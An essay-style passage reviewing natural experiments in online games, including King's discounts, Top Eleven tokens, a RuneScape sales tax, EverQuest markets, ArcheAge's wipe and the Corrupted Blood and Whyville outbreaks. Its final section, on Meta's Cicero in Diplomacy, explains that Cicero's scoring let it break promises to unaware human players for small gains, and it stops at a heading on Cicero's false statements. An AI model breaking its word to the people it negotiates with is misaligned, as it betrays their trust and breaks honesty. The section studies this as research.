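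King had previously offered only small discounts for large purchases. In the most extreme version of the experiment, players got more than 60% off medium-sized purchases and more than 70% off large ones (Peters, 2016, *Economics study finds volume discounts don't increase profitability for video game*). The offers lasted three months. Progressively deeper discounts raised the quantity sold by 6.7%, 11.2% and 44.9% compared with the standard discount (Wawro, 2016, *Big discounts on bulk IAP buys in mobile games barely affect earnings*). The average price fell by similar proportions, so revenue hardly changed.

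If quantity rises by 44.9% and revenue stays the same, the average price must have fallen by about 31%. The logarithmic formula then gives an elasticity of about −1. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the figure from Arden, because King's players influenced the average price by choosing larger or smaller packages.

Overall revenue was flat, but Peters reports that people who had made small, infrequent purchases tended to spend more when offered the largest discounts, while those who were already large buyers tended to spend less. The discounts attracted almost no new buyers and may have put some people off, since a small package looks like a bad deal beside a large one at 70% off. A company with more occasional buyers might therefore have gained from the same offer. The transport formula could give a rough estimate of the effect there, provided that each type of buyer responded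 the same way at both companies.

Economists have traditionally expected quantity discounts to raise profits, because a seller can use them to sell more to heavy users without cutting the price for everyone else. Evidence on soft drinks fits that view better. *An Empirical Model of Quantity Discounts with Large Choice Sets*, by Iaria and Wang, simulates removing quantity discounts from carbonated drinks. In the simulation, people bought 20.4% less and the industry's profit fell by 20.5%.

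Both results can be right. Iaria and Wang removed existing discounts in a statistical model, while King made its discounts deeper for real customers. The goods also differ. A family can drink more cola if there is more in the house, but a player needs gold bars only when a level is hard. Cola also costs money to make, while another million gold bars cost King almost nothing.

External validity is hardly a problem for King's own pricing, because the company experimented on the customers it wanted to know about. The experiment's length is a bigger concern. Levitt and colleagues found some evidence that buying had become a habit by the time prices returned to normal, so a permanent discount might have a different effect from a three-month one.

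### Free tokens in Top Eleven

Some experiments vary the amount of money players have and leave prices alone. In the football management game Top Eleven, players use tokens to bid against one another for virtual footballers. The operator, Nordeus, gives new players some tokens and sells more in packages costing roughly $2 to $100. *Results of a massive experiment on virtual currency endowments and money demand* (Živić, Andjelković and colleagues, 2017) describes a 28-day experiment in which about 575,000 new players started with 40, 80 or 120 tokens.

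Common sense suggests that people who get more tokens free will buy fewer. The paper's first model says the same:

`U = (ω + L)^σ / σ − L`

U is the player's satisfaction, ω is the number of free tokens, and L is the real money spent on extra tokens, in units that buy one token each. When σ is between 0 and 1, each extra token gives less pleasure than the one before. U is highest when the player spends `L* = 1 − ω`, so every free token replaces one that the player would have bought.

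The results did not fit this model. The table compares the two larger gifts with the usual 40 tokens. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the gift had no effect.

| Outcome | 80 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Players returning after one day | +4.5% (p = 0.005) | +5.3% (p = 0.006) |
| Players returning on the seventh day | +6.9% (p = 0.015) | +7.7% (p = 0.005) |
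| Active players making a first purchase each day | +8.1% (p = 0.054) | +4.0% (p = 0.197) |
| Average size of a first purchase | +14.0% (p = 0.057) | +34.8% (p = 0.005) |

Unsurprisingly, people who could afford better footballers came back more often. The larger first purchases are more interesting, but the evidence for them is weaker than one would expect from the number of players. Including comparisons between the two larger gifts, the paper reports 12 tests, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.004. The p-value for the 34.8% difference is slightly above that. The share of players who made a first purchase did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

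The average also covers only players who bought something. Random assignment made the groups alike when they joined, but the free tokens could have changed who became a buyer. Suppose five players spend $2 each and five spend $20 each, for an average of $11. If extra tokens lead two of the small spenders to buy nothing, the average rises to $13.25, although total spending falls from $110 to $106. The share of buyers in Top Eleven didn't fall, so this can't be the whole explanation, but a change in the mix of buyers would have a similar effect. Revenue per new player would be a better measure because it includes those who bought nothing.

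#### Whether the tokens caused inflation

Živić and colleagues use monetary economics to argue that the extra tokens caused inflation in the game, so players needed more tokens and bought them. In real economies, an increase in the money supply should first lower interest rates and only later raise the demand for money through higher prices. They think this later effect happens much sooner in a game.

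The experiment provides little support for the inflation explanation. The paper reports how many players returned and what they spent on tokens, but no auction prices, so inflation is an assumption. The explanation also requires the three groups to have bid in separate markets. The paper describes the groups as separate versions of the world but doesn't explain who bid against whom. If players from different groups competed for the same footballers, they all faced the same inflation, which can't explain why one group spent more.

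Nordeus also fixed the dollar price of tokens and would sell any number at that price. When a central bank fixes the quantity of money, interest rates can rise or fall as demand changes. Top Eleven had no interest rate, and its token price couldn't respond to demand. The experiment measured how much of a product customers bought at a set price.

Anchoring, the tendency to judge a number by comparison with one seen earlier, could produce the same result without any inflation. An item that costs 69 tokens seems expensive to someone who started with 40 and affordable to someone who started with 120. Živić and colleagues discuss this possibility, along with habit and a desire to act consistently, and admit that they can't tell which mattered most. Their second model can't tell either:

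`U = (ω + L)^σ / σ − ω^α L`

`L* = ω^(α/(σ − 1)) − ω`

The new number, α, makes spending less painful for players who received more tokens. If σ is 0.5 and α is −0.25, the best amount to spend is the square root of ω minus ω. Spending is 0.16 when ω is 0.04, rises to 0.25 when ω is 0.25, and falls to zero when ω is 1. The model can explain why a moderate gift raises spending. But the paper introduces α to represent anchoring and also uses it for inflation, so an estimate of α wouldn't show which of them affected spending.

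Nordeus could separate the two by giving extra tokens to a random half of the players in a single auction market. Any inflation would affect both halves equally, so a remaining difference in spending would have to come from anchoring or something else about the players themselves. Even if inflation turned out to matter, the result would apply better to an arcade that gives newcomers free tokens than to a national economy, because few people outside games buy their money from the institution that issues it.

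### A tax and a buyback in RuneScape

Operators change rules for their own reasons far more often than they run experiments. Such a change can serve as a natural experiment if it affects some cases but not similar ones. In December 2021, Jagex, the operator of Old School RuneScape, introduced a 1% tax on sales at the Grand Exchange, the game's main marketplace. It used the proceeds to buy expensive items from players and delete them, because it thought these items had become too common.

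Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva studied both measures in *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (2022), using a year of prices and sales collected through a program that about 75% of players used. The tax was not randomly assigned, but it had two thresholds. Items selling for less than 100 coins were exempt, and the tax was capped at 5 million coins per item, which applied from a price of 500 million.

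At the lower threshold, the researchers used regression discontinuity. An item worth 98 coins is much like one worth 102, except that only the second is taxed. If the tax discourages trade, sales should drop suddenly at 100 coins. They detected no drop. But the tax on a 100-coin item is a single coin, which few players would notice. Sellers could also avoid the tax by asking for 99, which would move items from above the threshold to below it.

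The tax rises by one coin for every 100 coins of price until the price reaches 500 million coins, then stays constant. If the tax affects sales, the relationship between price and sales should bend at that point, and researchers can estimate the effect from the size of the bend. This method, a regression kink design, indicated that a 1% tax reduced sales by 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 13%.

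Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues conclude that the tax had no meaningful effect on the volume of trade. That seems fair for the 100-coin threshold but not for the estimate at 500 million. Both estimates also use only sales made after the tax began. Repeating the analysis on sales from November, before the tax, would show whether the bend was already there.

#### Comparison with taxes on share trading

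Many countries tax trades on their stock exchanges, often to discourage speculation, and the European Union has considered doing so throughout the bloc. The RuneScape tax also raises the cost of a trade, but people's response to a tax depends on how easily they can avoid it. When Sweden taxed share trading in the 1980s, much of the trading in its most active shares moved to London. RuneScape players can avoid the Grand Exchange only by finding a buyer themselves, which takes time and may cost them more than the 1% tax.

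The tax's effect also depends on the purpose of the trade. A speculator who hopes to gain half a percent on each of a hundred trades can't make a profit under a 1% tax, while a player who sells an old sword to buy a better one pays the tax only once. The RuneScape data don't identify who made each trade, so researchers can't use them to estimate how the tax affected speculators. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues point to online marketplaces such as eBay as a closer match, whose fees also change at particular prices and whose customers mostly trade goods.

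#### The effect of the buyback

To study the buyback, the researchers compared the first 34 items that Jagex bought with other expensive items whose prices had little connection with theirs. Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the comparison items to estimate what would have happened without the buyback:

`effect = (targeted after − targeted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)`

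Prices of the targeted items rose by 12.3 log points and those of the comparison items by 5.3, where log points are close to percentages when changes are small. The estimated effect is the difference, about 7%. A week later Jagex targeted 27 more items, and their prices rose about 14% more than those of the comparison group. The sales tax applied to both groups, so its effect largely cancels out.

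The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the buyback. Their earlier trends were statistically indistinguishable, but Jagex had not chosen the targeted items at random, and their average price had been falling. The same update changed the rules of combat between players, according to Jagex's patch note on SteamDB. If those changes made powerful weapons and armor more useful, they could have caused some of the price rise.

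The researchers detected no effect on the number of targeted items sold. For the first 34 items, their data are consistent with anything from a 13% fall to an 8% rise, so this is weak evidence that sales stayed the same.

A large new buyer should raise prices in most markets, inside or outside a game, so the direction of the price effect is easy to believe. The size of the effect is harder to apply elsewhere. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues compare the measure to Australia's 1996 firearms buyback, but that program accompanied a ban that required owners to give up the banned guns. RuneScape players sold voluntarily and could keep finding new copies of the same items.

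#### Black-market gold

The tax should also have raised costs for people who sell RuneScape currency illegally, since many of them first earn it by selling items on the Grand Exchange. Seven popular sellers charged an average of about 49.5 cents per million coins, and the researchers found no change in this price around the time of the tax. They infer that the tax had no meaningful effect on the black market. But 1% of 49.5 cents is about half a cent, and prices normally ranged from 45 to 58 cents, so sellers could have passed on the entire tax without a visible change.

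PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party* reported that Jagex later doubled the tax to 2% to curb inflation. GamesRadar+ explained that much of the taxed gold disappears, while some still pays for the buyback. Researchers can use the higher rate to check the earlier estimates. If a 1% tax cut sales of the most expensive items by 6.9%, doubling it should have reduced them further.

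### Where traders and fighters gather

Natural experiments can also test theories about how groups settle on a custom. Castronova used the meeting places in EverQuest to study coordination games, in which people mainly want to make the same choice as everyone else. In the simplest version, two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, the first receives M and the second receives M + 1. If both choose Y, the rewards are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The players prefer different choices, but both would rather match than not.

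The theory implies that each server should have one main market, though not always in the same place. The survey of 40 servers fits both predictions. On most servers, more than 85% of respondents named the same zone in answer to an open question. Players with evil characters had trouble using the markets in Freeport, but they had to trade there anyway on servers where it was the main market.

The danger of attack alone can't explain why players on some servers agreed less about where the market was. On two servers where players could freely attack each other, only 69% of respondents agreed on its location, and Castronova suggested that the danger had discouraged traders from gathering. But two other servers with this kind of combat had 89% and 93% agreement.

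Seven times, the operator founded a new server by letting experienced players move there from crowded ones. The market on every original server was in East Commons, but players settled on East Commons again on only three of the new servers. They chose Greater Faydark on three others and Freeport on one. Castronova concluded that players weren't simply repeating what they remembered. The result partly answers Lehdonvirta's worry that people carry customs from server to server.

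Players on the new servers may not have chosen their market freely either. Seven other servers opened in the same period without such transfers, and six of them had their market in East Commons. With so few servers, the difference could be chance, but players with experienced characters might also have had practical reasons to prefer Faydark. Castronova's theory would then explain why traders gathered in one place, while the makeup of the population helped determine where.

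The operator later opened a zone called the Bazaar, where players could leave their characters to sell goods automatically. Traders on every server immediately abandoned the old markets for it. The designers' earlier marketplaces in the cities had mostly stood empty, so an official location wasn't enough to attract traders unless it was also convenient.

Moving a market in EverQuest takes little more than walking to another spot. Castronova compares these markets to the television industry in Los Angeles, but a studio that wants to leave has to sell buildings and persuade its employees to move. Television might therefore stay in Los Angeles even if nobody cared where the rest of the industry was. The game provides good evidence that coordination can keep a market in place, but no estimate of how much coordination contributes when moving is expensive.

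#### One battlefield in Dark Age of Camelot

Castronova's second case comes from Dark Age of Camelot, in which players from three realms fight over three frontier zones. Players on each of the more than 20 servers did most of their fighting in one zone, Emain Macha, even though the designers had given each realm castles and relics to defend, which could have drawn battles from zone to zone. Players earned personal points for killing enemies, whereas captured relics benefited the whole realm, so they mainly wanted to find opponents quickly.

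Players from Hibernia had to travel farther to Emain than the others but went anyway, because that was where the fighting was. Castronova takes this as further evidence for coordination, although he relies on general observation of the game rather than counts of battles. The evidence is also weaker than that from the EverQuest markets. Emain had open fields and gentle slopes, while the other two zones were mountainous and thickly forested. If players on every server choose the same place and it has an obvious advantage, that advantage may be enough to explain the choice. When the designers later changed the landscape, the fighting stopped concentrating there, which suggests that terrain mattered. In EverQuest, by contrast, players on 13 servers kept their markets elsewhere even though East Commons was arguably the best location.

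### A world about to be erased

Some rules affect every player, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. From December 2011 to February 2012, the Korean company XLGames ran a closed beta test of its MMO ArcheAge. The players knew that the company would delete all their characters and property at the end. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) uses 275 million records from 81,174 of these players to study how people behave when their actions will have no lasting consequences.

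Most players remained peaceful. In ArcheAge, killing a character of one's own race counts as murder and carries penalties. Murders became more common relative to permitted killings in the last third of the test, but only 334 players committed one in the final two weeks. The mood of the public chat remained slightly positive, and in some channels it improved.

The researchers had expected players to spend their money before it disappeared, but spending as a share of wealth stabilized after the fourth week and may have dropped slightly toward the end. Kang and colleagues suggest that players who buy a house or a boat want time to enjoy it, so they wouldn't wait until the last day. If so, a good test would look for extra spending several weeks before the end. Weekly figures for the whole population can't separate that extra spending from the usual pattern of saving early and buying later.

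To find out what was special about the end of the world, the researchers compared 3,150 players who stayed until the last day with 6,242 who had already quit. They checked whether any activity on each player's final day was unusually high or low for that player. Players in both groups sent more mail, traded more items and largely stopped completing quests and gaining levels. The paper's title refers to a saying attributed to Martin Luther, about planting an apple tree even if the world were to end tomorrow. Because players who quit earlier also stopped working toward future progress, knowing that their own time in the game was over seems to have been enough to change players' behavior.

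Killing other players ranked sixth among the activities most likely to increase on the last day of players who quit early, but only 48th for those who stayed. Kang and colleagues suggest that people who quit had lost their attachment to the game and their sense of responsibility toward others. That may be right, but those players chose their own last day, and some may have quit because a fight went badly, in which case the killing led them to quit. Players who stayed for 11 weeks were probably also more devoted to the game from the start.

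Kang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody died when ArcheAge's servers closed, and that players could have grown used to such endings in three earlier tests. The company also planned to release the game, so players could expect to meet again. A player who betrayed a guild in February might have wanted to rejoin it later. People facing a real catastrophe would lose far more than a character and could not expect to start again in a later version.

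A workplace is a closer comparison for ArcheAge than the end of the world. An employee who has resigned and one whose company is closing both know their last day, and both may meet their colleagues again. If the difference in ArcheAge came from leaving while others stayed, and not from the kind of person who leaves, employees who resign should break more rules in their final week than those whose whole workplace shuts down. Researchers could test this with employers' records of absence and theft, preferably from companies where the workers who later resigned had previously behaved much like the others.

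## A single unplanned event: the Corrupted Blood outbreak

XLGames knew when ArcheAge's test would end and recorded what its players did until then. Blizzard Entertainment, the operator of World of Warcraft, was much less prepared in September 2005, when Corrupted Blood, a disease it had programmed for a single fight, spread through the game's cities. The outbreak interested epidemiologists because they can't ethically infect a real city to see how people react. But most of what they know about the players' behavior comes from stories players told.

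### How the disease escaped

On September 13, Blizzard opened an area called Zul'Gurub, where groups of powerful characters could fight a winged serpent named Hakkar. During the fight, Hakkar infected one of the characters with a disease called Corrupted Blood, which spread to anyone standing nearby. PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague and other early disasters* explains that the serpent healed itself by drinking players' blood, so players could poison it by catching the disease on purpose.

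Corrupted Blood did roughly 300 points of damage every two seconds, and Blizzard intended an infection to last about ten seconds, so a single infection did about 1,500 points of damage. The strongest characters could survive that, but they could die within half a minute in a crowd that kept reinfecting them. Weak characters, which the designers had never expected to catch the disease, died almost at once.

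The disease got out through pets, the animals that fight alongside some players. Letting a pet die carried a heavy penalty, so players often dismissed their pets during dangerous fights, which put the animals into storage. Blizzard's developers told PC Gamer that the program stored the disease along with the pet and never checked for it afterward. A player could leave Zul'Gurub, travel instantly to a capital city and summon the pet, which infected everyone around it.

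Accounts differ on whether players also carried the disease out of Zul'Gurub themselves. *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds to shed light on real world epidemics* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) describes infected characters teleporting to cities before they died or recovered. According to the American Institute for Economic Research, the game cured players as they left the area but failed to cure their stored pets. The developers' description of the bug fits the institute's version, and Lofgren and Fefferman also thought pets did most of the spreading.

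Shopkeepers and guards in the cities caught the disease too. Designers make these non-player characters very strong to keep players from murdering them, so they survived and infected whoever came next. Balicer (2007), in *Modeling Infectious Diseases Dissemination Through Online Role-Playing Games*, pointed out that recovered players had no immunity. An outbreak would fade once most players in a city had died or fled, then flare up again when they came back.

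Blizzard asked players to keep infected pets away from crowds and to leave the cities if they were sick. Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014) recounts that the company then tried to move infected players to a separate area. Many refused or didn't know where to go, and a militia of players who tried to enforce the quarantine also failed.

Lofgren and Fefferman report that Blizzard ended the outbreak by resetting the affected servers and removing the disease. Balicer instead credits a curative spell that the company distributed to players. The full repair, which made pets immune, took nearly a month. This probably explains why Tufts Journal's *Virtual Plague* describes a five-day epidemic while other accounts describe a month-long one.

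### What players reportedly did

Many players fled. Some stayed in the wilderness and warned others not to go back to town, and some stopped playing until Blizzard fixed the problem. In GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic*, one player remembers that bodies lay all over the auction house in Orgrimmar, a capital city, until people stopped going there.

Other players hurried to infected areas to heal the sick. Lofgren and Fefferman suspect that this prolonged the epidemic, although it may also have saved many characters. Patients who stayed alive could keep infecting others, and healers caught the disease and carried it to the next place they visited. Healers also resurrected weak characters, who quickly caught the disease and died again.

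Some players went to infected cities out of curiosity. Lofgren and Fefferman, who both played the game, did this too, and Fefferman told Nautilus that they had never included such behavior in an epidemiological model.

A few players spread the disease on purpose, which gamers call griefing, or deliberately spoiling the game for others. Strong characters could survive long enough to infect weak ones, and some players caught the disease deliberately and teleported to new cities. The player who described Orgrimmar to GamesRadar+ was one of the spreaders and felt "a smug sense of satisfaction" at seeing the city deserted. Balicer speculates that pairs of players may have kept the disease going by healing each other all the way to a city, which would make the outbreak partly an act of biological warfare.

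### What records survive

Fefferman telephoned Blizzard during the outbreak to ask for data. The US Centers for Disease Control also approached the company about the outbreak. According to Nautilus, Blizzard had kept no record of where players were, how they moved, which spells they cast or whom they fought. Lofgren and Fefferman used forum posts and YouTube videos instead, and Balicer also used players' forums. No count of infections, deaths, healers or griefers appears to survive.

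Accounts of the outbreak often cite a figure of four million, which is roughly the number of people who played World of Warcraft at the time. Lofgren and Fefferman write that an estimated four million players "encountered" the epidemic, and some players gave Nautilus the same estimate for the number affected. But Nautilus also reports that the disease reached several servers, and the game ran on many more, so the true number could be far lower.

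Two decades later, *Even Recovering your Corpse was Lethal* (Naweed, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) became the first study to collect players' experiences systematically. It analyzed written recollections from 59 people, who described confusion, disbelief, keeping their distance from others and a sense that nobody was in control. These recollections are useful descriptions of how the outbreak felt, but they can't establish how many players felt or acted that way. The researchers also asked about COVID-19, which may have influenced what people remembered.

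Lofgren and Fefferman did estimate how fast the disease spread. They put its reproductive rate, which they called R0, at about 100 per hour in the capital cities, while noting that the actual value was not public. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage (2007), in *A pox on virtual plagues*, objected that R0 is not an hourly rate. It is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody is susceptible, counted over the whole time that person is contagious:

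`R0 = new infections per hour × hours contagious`

An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if below 1. At 100 infections an hour, a player who was contagious for ten seconds would infect 0.28 others on average, and the disease would soon disappear. A shopkeeper who stayed contagious for a whole day would infect 2,400. Nobody can tell from the hourly figure whether players alone could have sustained the epidemic unless they also know how long each kind of carrier stayed contagious.

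### Human choices in disease models

Epidemiologists often simulate outbreaks with artificial people who commute, shop and go to school. Lofgren and Fefferman point out that programmers have to use data about ordinary days for these simulations, although an epidemic changes what people do. In Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus*, Fefferman says that the models are very good at working out what a disease will do given the right assumptions about how people behave, but that "we're pretty bad at knowing what those assumptions should be".

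A game could supply the missing choices because real people control the characters, while researchers decide how contagious and deadly the disease is. Balicer suggests using games to test vaccines, isolation, and treatments that are free or for sale. Researchers could follow every character, whereas in real outbreaks they miss cases and lose touch with patients. Lofgren and Fefferman propose repeating the same outbreak on different servers and recreating historical epidemics in a game to check whether the results match what happened.

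The 2005 outbreak supports the case for planned experiments less well than Lofgren and Fefferman suggest. They write that numerical methods alone could not have predicted the failure of Blizzard's quarantine, because human decisions caused it. But they also blame the disease's extreme contagiousness and the company's inability to seal off any part of the world. Guards and shopkeepers were spreading the disease inside the cities, so the quarantine would probably have failed even if every player had obeyed it, and an ordinary simulation could have predicted that.

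The outbreak was more useful as a source of ideas. Lofgren told Nautilus that it had led to a heavy emphasis on how people really react, and Lofgren's models of hospital infections now include doctors and nurses who forget to wash their hands. One event is enough to suggest that a model should include careless, curious or malicious people. A modeler then has to decide how many to include, and that number can determine whether the model produces an epidemic.

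Suppose that an ordinary carrier infects 0.8 other people on average and a deliberate spreader infects 10. If 1% of carriers are deliberate spreaders, the average is below 1 and the disease dies out:

`0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.89`

If 5% of them are, the disease spreads:

`0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.26`

Nobody knows whether the share in World of Warcraft was near 1%, near 5%, or outside that range. Forum posts are a poor guide because players who infected a whole city had more reason to post about it than players who logged off.

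### Cheap death and deliberate infection

*Virtual plagues and real-world pandemics* (Oultram, 2013) critically examines whether the Corrupted Blood incident, and online games in general, could inform epidemic research. Missing records seriously weaken the incident as evidence, but a planned outbreak in a game with good logs would avoid that problem. Players lose little when their characters die, which limits the value of both.

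A character who died of Corrupted Blood came back to life with slightly damaged armor. Nick Yee, who studied avatars in Second Life, was playing that day and told Nautilus it was "simply hilarious" that everyone was dying and nobody knew why. Castronova compared losing a character to losing a pet, which hurts but is nothing like dying. Yee's colleague Jeremy Bailenson thought that the disease would trigger a basic survival instinct, much as people flinch from a virtual ball. That may hold for someone surprised by a spray of blood in the auction house, but it doesn't explain why someone would travel to an infected city to look.

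Because death had few lasting consequences in the game, players probably looked both kinder and crueler than they would in a real epidemic. They risked little by rushing in to heal strangers or by catching the disease for fun. Lofgren and Fefferman acknowledge that resurrection encourages risk and think researchers could estimate by how much. That seems optimistic, since no single correction would suit healers, tourists and griefers. Fefferman told Tufts Journal that nobody knew whether people respond to virtual and real outbreaks in the same way, but suspected that most players do.

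Hanage accepted that it was reasonable to worry about models built on data from ordinary days, but saw no reason to trust observations from World of Warcraft over those from real epidemics such as SARS, the respiratory disease that spread internationally in 2003. His point is hard to dispute when comparing SARS with Corrupted Blood, because people facing SARS had their lives at stake and researchers had studied the epidemic well. A planned game outbreak would still have the advantage that researchers could repeat it with a different disease or a cheaper treatment.

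Critics also told Lofgren that griefing had no real-world equivalent, because people don't make others sick on purpose. Lofgren answered early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in PC Gamer's *The researchers who once studied WoW's Corrupted Blood plague are now fighting the coronavirus*. People might not infect others intentionally, Lofgren said, but "wilfully ignoring your potential to get people sick is pretty close to that". Lofgren gave the example of someone who decides that the virus is no big deal, goes to a concert and then visits an elderly grandmother.

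The comparison works for the spread of a disease, since a careless carrier and a malicious one can infect the same number of people. It works less well for deciding what to do about them. Sick pay might persuade an employee with a fever to stay home, and a clear warning might do the same for the concertgoer. But a griefer who is warned that the disease is especially dangerous to weak characters could use that information to choose targets.

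Economists can also explain carelessness without evidence from griefers. The economist Chad Syverson told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that people take precautions only until the annoyance outweighs the reduction in their own risk. They don't fully consider the harm of infecting others. A model that included this behavior would already account for people like Lofgren's concertgoer.

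### Shopping during COVID-19

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) studied how people reacted to a real disease. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, they used cellphone records of visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses to find out how much of the collapse in shopping came from government orders. They used differences in local rules as a natural experiment, comparing businesses in the same commuting zone but on opposite sides of a state or county line.

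Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points, about 12%. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute most of the rest to individual choices. Visits began to drop before the orders took effect, fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and shifted from large, busy stores to quieter ones in the same industry. When states repealed their orders, business recovered only modestly.

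The 7-point estimate could be somewhat too low. If an order in one county frightened people in the next, visits would fall in both counties and the comparison would miss part of the order's effect. But this spillover would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion that most people stayed away by choice.

Players who abandoned the auction house in Orgrimmar behaved much like shoppers who avoided busy stores. The two responses went in the same direction, but their sizes can't be compared because nobody counted visits to the auction house. Players could also spend a week in the wilderness without missing anything essential, while households still had to buy food. Shutdown orders moved spending from restaurants and bars toward grocery stores, a shift with no obvious parallel in the game.

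An online game can produce firmer evidence when researchers design it for the purpose. In *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment*, Chen, Griffith and colleagues (2013) had people play a simple game where they could pay to protect themselves from a virtual disease. More players paid when protection was cheaper and when the game reported more infections. The response to reported infections, recorded seven years before COVID-19, is consistent with the fall in shopping during the pandemic in places where more people were dying.

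Corrupted Blood contributed little to the forecasts that governments used during the pandemic. The University of Melbourne's *Did an accidental 'blood plague' in World of Warcraft help scientists model COVID better?* observed that many of the behaviors reported in the game also helped spread COVID-19, and that human behavior remains the biggest source of uncertainty in disease models. But MMOGames' *WoW Wednesday* noted in its account of the article that modelers made no meaningful use of data from virtual outbreaks. Hardly any data from Corrupted Blood were available.

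### Planned outbreaks in Whyville

Researchers have since released diseases on purpose in Whyville, a virtual world where children and teenagers play science games to earn a currency called clams. Fefferman had already worked with Whyville's operator, Numedeon, on a disease called the Dragon Swooping Cough when TechRaptor's *How World of Warcraft Modeled a Pandemic* reported, during the COVID-19 pandemic, that no MMO company had accepted her offer to model more outbreaks.

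*Plagues and People* (Fields, Kafai and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team released the disease in December 2015 and again in April 2016. Numedeon infected 100 players and let the disease spread. Victims became contagious before they had symptoms. Their avatars then grew scales, roars interrupted their chat, and their salaries stopped for three days. These penalties were mild, but the team had chosen them to affect players' looks, conversations and money, which they cared about most.

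Players could protect themselves with a biohazard umbrella, which blocked about 95% of infections and cost 11,000 clams, enough to use up a typical player's savings. A lotion cost 30 clams and blocked 15%, while hand washing was free and blocked 10%. In an average week of the first outbreak, 33% of the players who later answered a survey used some form of protection, and 10.5% used an umbrella. No comparable percentage exists for any behavior during the Corrupted Blood outbreak.

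Some players in Whyville also tried to catch the disease. Those who said they liked it were more likely to report trying, but the correlation was only 0.11, so liking the disease accounted for about 1% of the variation. The fire-breathing and swooping avatars may have been part of the attraction, and few real diseases have symptoms that people enjoy.

The server logs also let Fields and colleagues compare the 747 survey responses with the behavior of 3,348 other players. People who took the survey tested themselves and used protection much more often, so the survey alone would have made the population look more careful than it was. Anyone who relies on forum posts about Corrupted Blood has the same problem, probably in a worse form, and no logs to correct it.

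In the second outbreak, the share of survey takers who tested themselves in an average week rose from 16.3% to 34.5%, but players used protection other than umbrellas less often. The researchers suggest that players may have felt safe because of a new vaccine, switched to measures they didn't have to repeat as often, or grown tired of precautions that didn't always work. They can't tell which, because they had introduced the vaccine, advertised the outbreak in advance and reorganized the information pages at once. Offering the vaccine to a random half of the players would have separated its effect from those of the other changes.

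*Designing the Virtual SPIKEY-20 Epidemic* (Strawhacker, Kafai and colleagues, 2021) describes another planned outbreak, in autumn 2020. SPIKEY-20 imitated COVID-19, except that it couldn't kill an avatar, and it infected 61 of 1,022 players. A respirator protected both its wearer and other people, while a cheaper mask protected only other people. Players used respirators far more. This may not be evidence for Syverson's view that people mainly protect themselves, because respirators stayed on, while players had to put on a new mask every time they entered a room.

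Only 275 of the 1,022 players took any action related to the epidemic in the two months that Strawhacker and colleagues studied. Some of the others may have logged in too rarely to notice it. People who ignore an epidemic seldom write about it, so a study based on written accounts would have missed most of these players.

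## AI agents negotiating in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy who compete online make promises in writing and then make their moves minutes later, so researchers can compare what they promised with what they did. Hardly any records survive of what players did during the Corrupted Blood outbreak. AI researchers have used Diplomacy to study whether AI agents keep their word, which also matters to anyone considering letting an agent negotiate with suppliers.

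### Promises that nothing enforces

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a power in the Europe of 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*). Each power starts with three or four centers, and the number it holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who captures 18 centers wins. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw.

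Every turn begins with pairs of players talking privately. Everyone then writes secret orders, which take effect at the same moment. The game has no dice and each unit has a strength of 1, so a lone army can't push out another. It needs support from a second unit, which often belongs to another player.

Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich. The attack fails without support. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support it, France attacks with strength 2 against 1 and takes Munich. But Italy may promise this support and then send another army into Marseilles, which France left empty because it trusted Italy. France can't change its orders, and the rules don't penalize Italy for betraying it. As *Should I Trust You?* (2025) points out, a deception only works if it goes undetected, so a player's reputation for honesty is most valuable just before a betrayal.

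### How Cicero chose its words

Meta's Cicero was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two parts, a language model that wrote messages and a planning system that chose moves. The language model learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 online games.

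The planner first predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then picked a move for Cicero and a move for the other player that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly agree to. The language model wrote a message to fit both moves. Filters then threw out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position, for instance by revealing an attack. The planner ran again whenever Cicero sent or received a message, and Cicero played the latest plan at the end of the turn.

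Cicero chose its own move by looking for the action, a, with the highest score:

`score(a) = u(a) + λ ln τ(a)`

Here u(a) is the expected result of action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would take it after the same conversation. The number λ sets how much weight τ(a) gets, and for Cicero's own moves it was only 0.003. Suppose results run from 0 for elimination to 1 for victory, and that a person who had made a certain promise would keep it 90% of the time and attack instead 1% of the time. The penalty for attacking rather than keeping the promise is 0.003 × ln(90), or about 0.0135. Cicero would therefore break the promise to improve its expected result by more than about 1.4 percentage points, so the promise had only a small influence on its move.

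From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who weren't told that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the people. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Negotiation rounds lasted only five minutes, which may have helped Cicero because it could write to six players without getting tired. Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the time pressure also kept players from noticing its mistakes.

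### Cicero's false statements

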